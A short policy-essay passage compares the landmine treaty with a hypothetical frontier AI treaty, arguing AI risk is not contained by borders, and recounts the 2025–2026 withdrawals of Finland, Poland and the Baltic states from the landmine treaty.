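The treaty succeeded in large part because it could work one country at a time. Mines mostly kill people where armies lay them, so a government that cleared its fields protected its own farmers even if Russia kept its stocks. Many members had also made or used mines, so they had something to give up. A similar treaty on frontier AI would lack both advantages. If 160 states without a frontier AI developer promised not to train a dangerous model, the number of dangerous models would stay the same, and a model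 trained elsewhere could still harm their citizens. But the treaty would need far fewer signatures to cover almost all of the technology, provided that the United States and China signed.

The great powers' absence from the landmine treaty weakened it after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines on a huge scale. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving, citing the growing military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus. The three Baltic states left that December, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and were no longer willing to give up a weapon that it had never renounced. The treaty has held in most other places.
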